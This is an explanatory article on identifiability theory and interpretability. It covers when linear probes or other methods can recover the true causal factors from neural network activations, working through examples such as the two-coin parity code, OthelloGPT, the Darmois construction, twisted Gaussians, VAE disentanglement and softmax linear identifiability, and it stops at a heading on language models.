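# Why better reconstruction can hide the causal variables that interpretability looks for

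## What it means to find a causal variable inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output from its input. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights until the outputs score well, but nobody specifies which intermediate quantities the network should compute. Many researchers hope that some of these quantities match real things, such as the position of an object in front of a camera, the state of a board game or, in a large language model, something that could reasonably be called a belief or a goal.

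Identifiability theory is the part of statistics that works out when hidden variables can be recovered from data. It began with factor analysis and independent component analysis, two methods for inferring hidden sources from measurements that mix them. Causal representation learning has since extended it to hidden sources that influence one another. Some results show that no value of the training loss, however low, is enough to identify the true hidden variables. Others show that a good enough predictor recovers them up to a linear transformation, and others that lowering the loss can move a network further from them. Comparing these results requires a precise definition of "recover", which takes some notation.

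The latent factors z are the unobserved variables that helped generate the data. A mixing function g, usually nonlinear, turns them into the data x = g(z). The network's encoder f turns the data into activations h = f(x) = f(g(z)), the list of numbers at some layer inside the network. For a camera pointed at a moving ball, z holds the ball's position and the lighting, x holds the pixels, and h holds the activations the network computes from the pixels. A researcher who sees only h wants to infer z.

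An intervention is a deliberate change to one variable, made to see what else changes. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) describes it as fixing the variable at a chosen value, so that its usual causes no longer affect it but the change still affects whatever depends on it. A latent factor counts as a causal variable when someone can intervene on it and it affects other variables. Pixels mostly don't qualify. Setting one pixel of a microscope image to white does nothing of interest, whereas adding a drug to the cells changes a hidden state that shows up in many pixels at once.

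Training does not use z. A reconstruction loss measures the error when a decoder rebuilds x from h, such as the average squared difference in pixel values. A prediction loss measures the cross-entropy between the network's predicted probabilities and the token or label that occurred. On average, this loss equals a constant set by the randomness in the data, plus the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which is zero only when the two agree. Since neither formula contains z, either loss can reach its minimum even when h is related to z in a strange way.

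Statisticians studied this problem long before deep learning. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable when two different parameter settings never produce the same distribution of data. Their example of a model that fails this test is a program that simulates a coin. It draws a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 10 both give heads about 69% of the time. No number of tosses can distinguish these two settings, and Hyvärinen and colleagues write that it seems futile to interpret the estimates of such a model.

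### Grades of recovery

Strict uniqueness is usually too strong a requirement, so theorems guarantee recovery only up to a stated class of changes. The running example in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these classes. It is a circuit whose factors are temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V.

| Grade | Activations as a function of the factors | In the circuit |
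|---|---|---|
| Exact | h = z | (T, R, I, V) |
| Up to permutation and scaling | h = PDz, where P reorders the factors and D rescales each one | (3V, 2T, −R, 0.5I) |
| Up to a linear map | h = Az + b, with A invertible | four different weighted sums of T, R, I and V |
| Up to any invertible map | h = φ(z), with φ any reversible function | any scrambling that loses nothing |

Joshi and colleagues also define a side branch in which each activation is a nonlinear but invertible function of a single factor, such as R³ in place of R. This keeps the factors separate but does not preserve their scale. When a network has far more activations than factors, as real networks often do, the linear grade means that some linear function of h returns z, and a factor is linearly recoverable when a linear function of h predicts it accurately.

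The usual test is a linear probe, a linear regression or linear classifier that a researcher trains to predict a labelled factor from h. Its R² is the share of the factor's variance that the probe explains, calculated as 1 minus the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the factor. An R² of 1 means perfect linear recovery, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average. For the stricter permutation grade, researchers use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) describes a version that pairs each factor with a different activation so that the sum of their absolute correlations is as large as possible, then averages those correlations over the pairs.

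A model can score well on linear alignment even when its individual activations do not match individual factors. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) trained small networks on synthetic data, with as many activations as factors, and got near-perfect linear alignment in every configuration. Each activation matched a single factor only when the factors were sparse and the activations could not go negative.

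MCC can also overstate how well a representation recovers the true factors. Joshi and colleagues showed that it approaches 1 when the factors correlate strongly with one another, even if every activation mixes all of them. It also rises for pure noise when there are many activations and few samples. Their formula gives an MCC of roughly 0.4 for 16,000 random activations scored on 100 samples. R² was less affected by both problems, but it does not distinguish a linear mixture from a one-to-one match.

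### Two bits that a linear probe cannot read

The loosest grade is much weaker than the linear grade, as an example with two coin flips shows. Let z1 and z2 be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose a network's two activations are h1 = z1 and h2 = z1·z2.

| z1 | z2 | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

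All four states stay distinct, so h loses no information. Because z1·z1 is always 1, the product h1·h2 equals z1·z1·z2, which is z2. A decoder that multiplies the two activations therefore recovers both factors, and from them the input x, with zero reconstruction loss.

A linear probe for z2 predicts a·h1 + b·h2 + c, and its loss is the average of (z2 − a·h1 − b·h2 − c)². Since z2, h1 and h2 all square to 1, the squared terms in the expansion add up to 1 + a² + b² + c². The cross terms are multiples of z2·h1 = z1·z2, z2·h2 = z1, h1·h2 = z2, and z2, h1 and h2 on their own. Each of these is +1 exactly as often as −1, so the cross terms average to zero. Only the squared terms remain, so the loss is smallest when a, b and c are all zero. The remaining error is 1, which is the whole variance of z2, so the probe's R² is 0.

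No straight line can separate the two states with z2 = +1 from the other two, because they sit at opposite corners of a square. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four corners right. The other factor, z1, has an R² of 1, and the MCC of the whole representation is 0.5.

The activations h1 and h2 are also independent fair coin flips, with the same joint distribution as z1 and z2, so someone who saw only h would have no reason to doubt that they were the factors. The impossibility theorems in the next section generalize this symmetry. Edits also go wrong. If the researcher flips h1 inside the network to change only z1, z2 flips too, because the decoder computes z2 as h1·h2.

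Something similar happened with OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that nonlinear probes read the board from its activations with high accuracy while linear probes did poorly, which looked like evidence of a nonlinear code. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compares two ways of labelling the squares. When the labels were black, white or empty, linear probes peaked at 75.0% and nonlinear probes reached 98.7%. Always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game gave 61.8%. When the labels were mine, yours or empty, from the current player's perspective, linear probes reached 99.6%. The network codes each disc relative to the current player. With +1 and −1 as labels, a disc's colour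 is its relative colour times whose turn it is, just as z2 is h1·h2.

So a factor can fail the linear test under one description and pass under another that carries the same information. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. The list of factors can also be a matter of choice. In the circuit, temperature (T) fixes R, and Ohm's law fixes V given I and R, so T and I alone carry all the information in the four factors.

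### Why interpretability asks for the linear grade

There is good reason to forbid probes from multiplying, even when multiplying h1 by h2 recovers z2 perfectly, because flexible probes can find things that are not there. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a two-layer nonlinear probe for the colours of objects, run on six language models. The right answer was among the probe's top ten guesses 82–88% of the time. An identical probe trained on randomly shuffled labels scored 88–99%, so the first score was no evidence about colour.

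*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies causal abstraction, a method that matches a network to a simple algorithm by swapping internal values between inputs and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching may use any invertible map. In its experiments, even untrained, randomly initialised language models matched an algorithm for a grammatical task with 100% accuracy. We therefore learn almost nothing about a network from finding that a variable can be recovered up to any invertible map.

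Another, more mechanical reason is that each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations, which makes it a linear probe, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) points out. The next layer can pick up a linearly recoverable factor in that first step, but it would need further nonlinear computation to recover z2 in the two-bit example.

None of this proves that networks store everything linearly. Lee and colleagues list exceptions, such as days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers in a spiral. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, nobody had found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, though some features take up several dimensions. The linear limit is a working assumption that has held up fairly well, and some such limit is needed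 because a successful match means very little without one.

### Agreement between models and agreement with the world

If a team trains the same network twice from different random starts and the two sets of activations match up to a rotation, the match does not by itself show that either run found something real. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) call agreement between trained models statistical identifiability. It holds when, for any two networks that minimise the loss, some simple map, such as a linear one, carries the activations of one onto those of the other within a stated tolerance. Structural identifiability is agreement between a model and the world, meaning that some simple map carries the model's activations onto the true factors.

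Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because if two networks' representations are each an invertible linear map of z, they are also linear maps of each other. The reverse isn't true, since two networks that both learn h = (z1, z1·z2) have identical representations, but a linear probe for z2 has an R² of 0 on both.

Real networks learn fairly similar representations. Nelson and colleagues compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The average gap between the copies' representations was 13% of the diameter of the representation space after the best linear map, and 22% when they allowed only a reordering of units. This similarity is evidence about training, but it doesn't show how either copy's representations relate to the processes that produced the text.

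(The vocabulary is not settled. Moran and Aragam use "statistical identifiability" for recovering the factors, as opposed to recovering the arrows of cause and effect between them. Their contrast matters in its own right, since a researcher can know every factor and still not know which one drives which.)

### Causes, features in use and dictionary entries

"The causal variable" can mean a cause in the world, a feature the model uses, or a feature that a tool reports. Papers often switch between these meanings.

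Identifiability theory is about causes in the world, such as the position of a ball in front of a camera. The position counts as a cause under the definition above because someone can move the ball and the pixels change in a predictable way. One objection is that the position is only a summary people give of a vast arrangement of particles. It describes those particles at the same instant, so it cannot come before them and produce the light that reaches the camera. On this view, a model's latent variable is an abstraction and not a physical cause of the data. This may well be right as metaphysics, but it matters little to the theory, because the definition relies on interventions. The objection is stronger when z is not something anyone could change in the world, as with the random noise that an image generator turns into a picture. Such a model can fit its data very well even if z doesn't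 correspond to anything that produced the data.

A model uses a feature if its later computation depends on that feature. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature confuses this with the feature merely being decodable, since a probe can read from h a fact that every later layer ignores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise treats ordinary probes as showing what is decodable, and calls for interventions before anyone claims a mechanism. Nanda and colleagues intervened on OthelloGPT by pushing the activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction for a chosen square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the push. In that network, the decodable feature is also the one the model uses, and it matches the board. This need not hold in general, since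 a network could run all its later computation on h2 from the two-bit example, which corresponds to neither factor.

Dictionary features come from tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active units in a large dictionary. Each unit is a hypothesis about the model. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested such hypotheses on two language models, using sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most dictionary features tracked only one of these concepts, although reading a concept well generally took about ten features together. They then steered the models by raising the feature that best matched each concept. Judging by the correlational scores, this should have changed only that concept, but it often changed several others.

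## The view that no loss value can single out the true factors

In the two-coin example, the activations had the same distribution as the true factors and the decoder rebuilt the data perfectly, yet a linear probe could not predict one of the two factors at all. Identifiability theorists have shown that this is normal. If the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function, infinitely many wrong codes fit the data exactly as well as the right one. On this view, even a perfect loss is no evidence that a network has found the true factors.

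### Linear mixtures can be unmixed

Separating mixed voices is a related problem that does have a solution. Suppose several people talk at once and each of several microphones picks up a different weighted sum of their voices. The recordings are x = Az, where the voices z are independent and the matrix A is invertible. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) looks for a matrix that turns x back into independent components.

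Independent component analysis (ICA) cannot recover Gaussian factors. The density of a standard normal vector z depends only on the distance from the origin, so a rotated copy of z has the same distribution, and no amount of data can distinguish the two. Most other distributions lack this symmetry. For example, if z1 and z2 are independent fair coin flips worth +1 or −1, a 45° rotation gives (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z1 − z2)/√2. These are uncorrelated, but exactly one of them is always zero, so they are not independent and ICA can reject them.

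With two factors, the general proof takes a few lines. Rescale the data so that the estimated components y1 and y2 are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Leaving aside reflections, only an unknown rotation by some angle α then separates them from the factors:

z1 = y1 cos α + y2 sin α, and z2 = −y1 sin α + y2 cos α.

Let ℓ1 and ℓ2 be the logarithms of the factors' densities, which we assume are smooth. The log density of y is ℓ1(z1) + ℓ2(z2). If y1 and y2 are independent, it is also a function of y1 plus a function of y2, so differentiating it once by each must give zero:

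cos α · sin α · (ℓ1″(z1) − ℓ2″(z2)) = 0 for all z1 and z2.

This holds if α is a multiple of 90°, in which case the estimates are the true factors up to order and sign. Otherwise ℓ1″ and ℓ2″ must both equal the same constant everywhere, which happens only if both factors are Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove the same result for any number of factors, provided at most one is Gaussian. In practice, ICA can search for the directions along which the data look least Gaussian, because a sum of independent variables tends to be more Gaussian than its parts.

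### The Darmois construction

No similar result holds for a general nonlinear mixture x = g(z). The statistician Georges Darmois gave a counterexample in the early 1950s, and Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised it slightly in 1999.

1. Take two observed variables, such as a person's height x1 and weight x2.
2. Replace height with its percentile in the population, u1 = P(X1 ≤ x1).
3. Replace weight with its percentile among people of the same height, u2 = P(X2 ≤ x2 | X1 = x1).
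4. Among people of any given height, u2 is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Knowing someone's height therefore tells us nothing about u2, so u1 and u2 are independent.
5. To decode, look up the height that belongs to u1, then the weight that belongs to u2 at that height. No information is lost.
6. Stretch u1 and u2 separately to give them any distributions you like, including those of the true factors.

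The resulting code has independent components and zero reconstruction error, and building it requires no knowledge of what causes height or weight. Starting with weight gives another code with the same properties, made up of the weight percentile and the height percentile among people of the same weight. The two codes generally disagree, and neither needs to contain anything like genes or childhood nutrition.

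*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) notes that if independence is the only criterion, any observed variable could count as an independent component, which it calls absurd. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that the same argument applies after any initial transformation of the data, so any variable transformed this way could also pass for a true factor. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that the problem always has infinitely many solutions when the mixing functions are unrestricted.

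Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) observe in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that the construction also produces independent components when the true factors depend on each other. So independence among a network's units doesn't show that the factors in the world are independent.

Independent non-Gaussian factors can be recovered when the mixing is linear, but not when it is nonlinear. Gresele and colleagues describe a way to scramble independent factors of any shape. The method uses percentiles to convert each factor to a standard bell curve, rotates the result, and converts back. For example, if two uniform factors have the values 0.9 and 0.5, the matching points on the bell curve are 1.28 and 0. A 45° rotation moves them to 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.82. Over the whole population, the new pair is still uniform and independent, but each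 number now depends on both original factors.

### A perfect code that a linear probe can barely read

These examples show that a code can be wrong, but not how badly a linear probe would do on it. A twisted Gaussian gives an exact answer. Let z1 and z2 be independent standard normal factors, and let r² = z1² + z2². Rotate each point about the origin by the angle θ = k·r²/2, so that points further out turn further:

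h1 = z1 cos θ − z2 sin θ, and h2 = z1 sin θ + z2 cos θ.

The points at any given radius are spread evenly around a circle, and rotating the circle keeps them evenly spread. Since no point changes its radius, h has the same standard normal distribution as z. A decoder can also compute r from h and rotate each point back, so reconstruction is perfect for every k.

To find the R² of a linear probe for z1, we need the correlations of z1 with h1 and h2. All the variables have mean 0 and variance 1, so these correlations are the averages of z1·h1 and z1·h2. Averaged around a circle, z1² is r²/2 and z1·z2 is zero. Write s = r²/2, which follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Then

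- average of z1·h1 = average of s·cos(ks) = (1 − k²)/(1 + k²)²
- average of z1·h2 = average of s·sin(ks) = 2k/(1 + k²)²

Both come from one integral. The average of s·e^(iks) is ∫ s·e^(−(1−ik)s) ds from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 − ik)², and its real and imaginary parts are the two results. Because h1 and h2 are uncorrelated, the probe's R² is the sum of the squared correlations:

R² = [(1 − k²)² + 4k²]/(1 + k²)⁴ = (1 + k²)²/(1 + k²)⁴ = 1/(1 + k²)².

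| k | Correlation of z1 with h1 | Correlation of z1 with h2 | Linear R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

By symmetry, the same R² holds for z2. Reconstruction error and any penalty for dependent or non-Gaussian codes are zero in every row, so a researcher can't use either to choose between these codes.

Specialists have missed twists like this. In *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022) used one from Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 paper as a counterexample to a recent theorem by Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan. Wang and Jordan had concluded, roughly, that factors are identifiable if each can take its full range of values whatever the others are. Ghosh and colleagues spread two factors evenly over a square and twisted only the points inside a circle. The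 twisted factors still filled the square, so they met the theorem's conditions without matching the originals. Wang and Jordan added an assumption in a revised version.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version of this result. For any two or more independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many invertible maps that keep the joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. Each map gives a different account of how the observed data x arose, with the same distribution of x. A method that receives only x can't distinguish these accounts, so a code that correctly separates the factors under one account thoroughly mixes them under another. They conclude that learning the factors without labels is impossible unless both the model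 and the data have some helpful structure. Real data may well have such structure, so they don't conclude that it is impossible in practice.

### Better factors at the price of reconstruction

In the late 2010s, many researchers tried to supply this structure through the training loss. They wanted disentangled codes, in which each unit follows one factor, and most used variational autoencoders (VAEs). For each input, a VAE's encoder outputs a bell curve over possible codes instead of a single code. The loss is the reconstruction error plus the KL divergence between that bell curve and a standard normal distribution. In 2016 Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1. This often improved disentanglement, but it made the reconstructions worse.

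Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, explained the trade by splitting the KL term in two. Let q(h) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset and p(h) the standard normal. Then

average KL term = I(x; h) + KL(q(h) ‖ p(h)),

where I(x; h) is the mutual information, the amount that the code reveals about the input. Raising β pushes q(h) towards the standard normal, whose components are independent. But it also penalises the code for carrying information about the input, and the decoder needs that information. Their analysis implies that some β above 1 gives the best disentanglement, with a higher reconstruction error than an ordinary VAE. Choosing β by reconstruction error alone would therefore pick the wrong model.

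Their own method, FactorVAE, leaves the KL term at its ordinary weight and adds a separate penalty on total correlation, a measure of dependence between units. They tested it on 737,280 small images of flat shapes, using a score based on which unit varies least when one factor is held fixed. FactorVAE scored about 0.82 and β-VAE about 0.73 at the same reconstruction error. On a set of 3D scenes the best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE had the lower reconstruction error, 3,515 against 3,570.

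So at least part of the trade-off between reconstruction and disentanglement came from β-VAE's particular penalty. But the impossibility result also applies to FactorVAE. Kim and Mnih note that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentangling independent factors, since a code with no information about the input also has a total correlation of zero. The twisted Gaussian has a total correlation of zero too, for every k.

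Locatello and colleagues then compared six such methods, including β-VAE and FactorVAE, by training more than 14,000 models on eight image datasets with known factors. They used six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each method, and all the models had the same architecture, with ten code units. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

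They also checked whether someone without labels could have picked out the good models. They compared disentanglement with reconstruction error, the KL term, the VAE's overall training objective and total correlation, and found some correlations but no consistent pattern. Copying good settings from a labelled dataset barely helped. When the dataset and the score both changed, the copied settings did at least as well as a random choice in 52.7% of trials.

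This is strong evidence about small VAEs of that period but weaker evidence about linear recovery. Most disentanglement scores reward a close match between single units and single factors, so a network whose code was just a rotation of the true factors could score badly. The experiment shows that training with these losses didn't reliably find the right axes, but not how many of the models had transformed the factors nonlinearly.

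### Real networks are not arbitrary functions

The main reply to all this is that the impossibility proofs allow any smooth invertible function, while trained networks and physical processes are probably much tamer. One way to use this is to restrict the mixing function. Gresele and colleagues propose that each factor should influence the data in its own direction, at right angles to the influence of the others. In the microphone example, this means that the speakers haven't positioned themselves to suit one another or the recording equipment. The condition rules out many of the standard counterexamples, though Ghosh and colleagues, several of whom worked on the proposal, describe it as a first step and not a full identifiability result. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA with Unconditional Priors* also relies on assumptions about the mixing process alone. (Others add information instead,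 such as labels or interventions.)

Nelson and colleagues instead assume that the decoder is a near-isometry, meaning that it nearly preserves distances. It stretches or shrinks the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + L, where L is small. They argue that common training techniques push networks towards near-isometry, and that some simple images have the same property. For example, when a white square slides across a black frame, each small step turns a thin strip of pixels white on one side and an equal strip black on the other. The size of this change is the same wherever the square starts, so distances between images track distances between positions.

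Near-isometry rules out strong twists. At r² = 2, the average value, the twist with k = 1 stretches some short distances 2.4-fold and compresses others by as much. With k = 0.1, the change is only 1.1-fold, and a linear probe still has an R² of 0.98. A decoder that barely distorts distances therefore can't hide the factors very well, provided that the world's own mixing doesn't distort distances either.

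What Nelson and colleagues prove depends on whether reconstruction is perfect.

Suppose every network that minimises the loss produces the same outputs, even if these are blurred versions of the inputs. If the decoders are near-isometries, the codes of any two such networks approximately match up to a rotation, reflection or shift. The proof maps each point in one network's code to the point in the other's that decodes to the same output. This map nearly preserves distances, so it must be close to a rigid motion. The remaining error is at most a constant times √(2L + L²), which rises from 0.14 times the constant at L = 0.01 to 0.46 times at L = 0.1. Linear ICA can then remove most of the leftover rotation, so that the two codes match unit by unit, apart from order and sign. However, the networks can agree with each other in this way without matching the true factors.

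To recover the true factors, Nelson and colleagues add three assumptions. The autoencoder must reconstruct the data exactly, the true mixing function must itself be smooth, invertible and nearly isometric, and the factors must be independent and non-Gaussian. The code then matches the factors up to a small error and a rigid motion, and linear ICA recovers them up to order and sign. A network that reconstructs the data imperfectly may still recover an approximation to the process behind the data, but Nelson and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover this case.

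In practice, they train a plain autoencoder with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and then run linear ICA on its code. They tested this method on four image datasets. The table gives modularity, which measures how far each unit encodes only one factor. β-TCVAE is another VAE that penalises total correlation.

| Dataset | Plain autoencoder | Autoencoder + ICA | β-VAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
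| Shapes3D (simple rendered shapes) | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D (rendered living room) | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Isaac3D (rendered kitchen) | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MPI3D (photographs of a robot) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

ICA only applies a linear map, so its large gains on the rendered images suggest that much of the apparent failure of plain autoencoders was a rotation, which a linear probe would have undone anyway. This is probably the best evidence against reading the impossibility theorems too literally, but ICA hardly improved modularity on the photographs. Nelson and colleagues also took the VAE scores from an earlier study by Kyle Hsu and colleagues and, like that study, used the true factors to choose among trained models. The table therefore shows what each method can do at its best, but these results don't solve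 Locatello and colleagues' problem of picking the good model without labels.

Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained to fill in hidden parts of microscope images of cells. They used its code to predict whether a gene had been disrupted, testing on experimental batches not used to train the classifier. For the gene MTOR, the score (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.663 with the raw code, 0.690 after rescaling the code to remove correlations, and 0.705 after ICA. A random rotation in place of ICA gave 0.679, so the particular axes ICA found made a modest difference. Masked training prevents perfect reconstruction, so the theorem about true factors doesn't strictly apply to this network.

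The weakest point in the reply is its assumption about the world. Suppose the world produces x by applying the k = 1 twist to z. A network that copies x into its code then has zero reconstruction error and a perfectly isometric decoder, but a linear probe for z has an R² of only 0.25. No test on x alone could reveal the problem, because twisted and untwisted factors give the same distribution of x. Nelson and colleagues list the difficulty of testing near-isometry as their main limitation.

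Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, show that the assumption can fail for ordinary factors. They argue that VAEs do well on the standard datasets because distances between images happen to match distances between factors. Their counterexample resembles a chess piece that can stand only in the middle of a square. Moving it by one square changes as many pixels as moving it by seven, so pixel distances don't show which squares are neighbours. Leading VAE methods failed to disentangle position in a dataset built this way. When Michlo and colleagues changed only the reconstruction loss, so that it reflected how far apart the positions were, the methods worked.

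The theorem about true factors is even harder to apply to text, because it requires a smooth invertible map from factors to data, and tokens are discrete. The result about agreement between networks extends to language models, but ICA has had limited success with them. On the two copies of Pythia-160M, ICA closed 25% of the gap between the best reordering of units and the best rigid map, compared with nearly 60% for a pair of masked autoencoders.

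## The view that good predictors recover the factors up to a linear map

The twisted Gaussian had zero reconstruction error because the decoder could undo the twist. Language models and image classifiers instead predict a token or a label through a final linear layer, which can stretch and rotate the activations but can't untwist them. Any nonlinear computation therefore has to happen in earlier layers. On the optimistic view, this means a linear probe can read the factors from the activations of a good enough predictor.

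### Two perfect predictors agree up to a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved part of this. They studied networks whose predictions take the softmax form

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible labels y′. Here f(x) is the list of M activations just before the output layer, and g(y) is the output vector of label y, not the mixing function. In a language model, x is the text so far, y is a possible next token, and g(y) is that token's row in the output matrix.

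The theorem also requires a diversity condition, which is that there are M + 1 labels y0, y1, …, yM for which the M differences g(yi) − g(y0) are linearly independent. A classifier with 512 activations therefore needs at least 513 classes. Language models usually have enough labels, since they have tens of thousands of tokens and only thousands of activations.

Suppose two networks, (f, g) and (f′, g′), give the same probabilities for every input, and both meet the condition on the same labels.

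1. The networks agree on the odds between any label yi and y0.
2. The sums in the denominators cancel, so taking logarithms gives (g(yi) − g(y0))·f(x) = (g′(yi) − g′(y0))·f′(x).
3. Collect the M difference vectors as the columns of two matrices, L and L′. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. Both matrices are invertible, so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x).

The matrix in the last line is the same for every x, so one network's activations are a linear function of the other's, however deep and nonlinear the two networks are.

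The proof requires two models to give identical probabilities, and models whose probabilities are only close can still have quite dissimilar representations. Roeder and colleagues tested how nearly the result holds for networks trained in practice. When they trained pairs of networks on small photographs, the linear similarity within a pair rose with training time, the amount of data and the number of hidden units. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were much more similar, up to a linear map, than the three earlier layers they checked. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer, but the four models differ in width and so don't strictly meet its conditions.

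This theorem relates models to each other but doesn't relate them to the world. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point. For example, suppose the two coins, z1 and z2, determine the probabilities of three labels, and the log odds of the second and third labels against the first are z1 and z1·z2. A network with activations (z1, z1·z2) and output vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) predicts perfectly. By the theorem, the activations of every other perfect predictor that has two activations and meets the diversity condition are a linear map of the same pair, so a linear probe can't read z2 from any of these networks.

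### Treating the world as a second softmax model

The same algebra applies if we treat the world as one of the two models. Suppose the true log odds between labels are linear in the factors z, so that p(y|z) is a softmax of W\*z for some fixed matrix W\*. Then z can replace f′(x) in the proof, and a perfect predictor's activations must be linearly related to z. Zhou and Klindt prove this for factors with any distribution, if the network has enough activations.

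The labels depend only on the combinations of factors in W\*z, so only those combinations are recoverable. If the network has spare activations, directions that don't affect its output can contain anything, including nonlinear functions of z. Similarly, *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that the activations of a perfect next-token predictor can still vary in directions that have no effect on the next token.

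Why should log odds be linear in the factors? Reizinger and colleagues derive this from a picture of the world as clusters. The vector of factors z lies on a sphere of radius 1, and each class c has a centre v_c on the same sphere. Examples of a class scatter around its centre according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve wrapped onto the sphere:

p(z|c) ∝ exp(κ v_c·z),

where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

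p(c|z) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ exp(κ v_c′·z).

This is a softmax model with z as its activations and κv_c as its output vectors. If the centres are spread out enough to satisfy the diversity condition, a classifier that reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy must have activations that are linear in z. The labels don't need to mean anything. In another version of the theorem, each training image has its own label, shared only with altered copies of that image.

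Class labels reveal where an example lies within its class because a perfect classifier outputs the exact probability of every class. An example near the edge of its cluster could also have come from a neighbouring one, and the probabilities for all the classes together fix its position.

Reizinger and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic data and then fitted linear probes for z. They used 5 factors, 100 classes and κ = 10, except where the table lists other values.

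| Setting | Linear R² |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.998 |
| 10 factors | 0.972 |
| 20 factors | 0.821 |
| 10 classes | 0.975 |
| Tighter clusters (κ = 50) | 0.655 |
| Normal instead of von Mises–Fisher scatter | 0.996 |
| Laplace instead of von Mises–Fisher scatter | 0.854 |

Recovery mostly holds up when the scatter differs from what the theorem assumes. It drops at 20 factors and at κ = 50, even though both settings meet the theorem's assumptions about the data, so these drops must come from finite data or imperfect training. For κ = 50, Reizinger and colleagues suggest that too many samples crowd around the class centres. This makes sense, since tight clusters leave few uncertain cases from which to learn positions.

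They also trained networks to classify the objects in images from the benchmark that Locatello and colleagues used for VAEs, then probed the networks for factors they had not been trained to predict. On photographs of a robot, the correlation between probed and true position was 0.83 for one axis and 0.71 for the other, where 0.71 corresponds to about half the variance. A probe on raw pixels reached only 0.14 and 0.44. On drawings of flat shapes, the correlations for position and size were between 0.92 and 0.99.

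This is a good result for linear probes, but the theorem doesn't explain it. The flat-shape dataset has only three shapes, so W\* has a rank of at most 2, and the theorem guarantees recovery of at most two combinations of factors. A perfect classifier of those shapes could discard position, but the networks kept it, probably because of their architecture and training.

The true factors behind natural photographs are unknown, so Reizinger and colleagues probed for yes-or-no labels that people had given to ImageNet images, such as whether the object is darker than usual. Linear probes on trained classifiers predicted most labels better than chance, although some could also be read from raw pixels or untrained networks.

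### Language models and the log of the posterior

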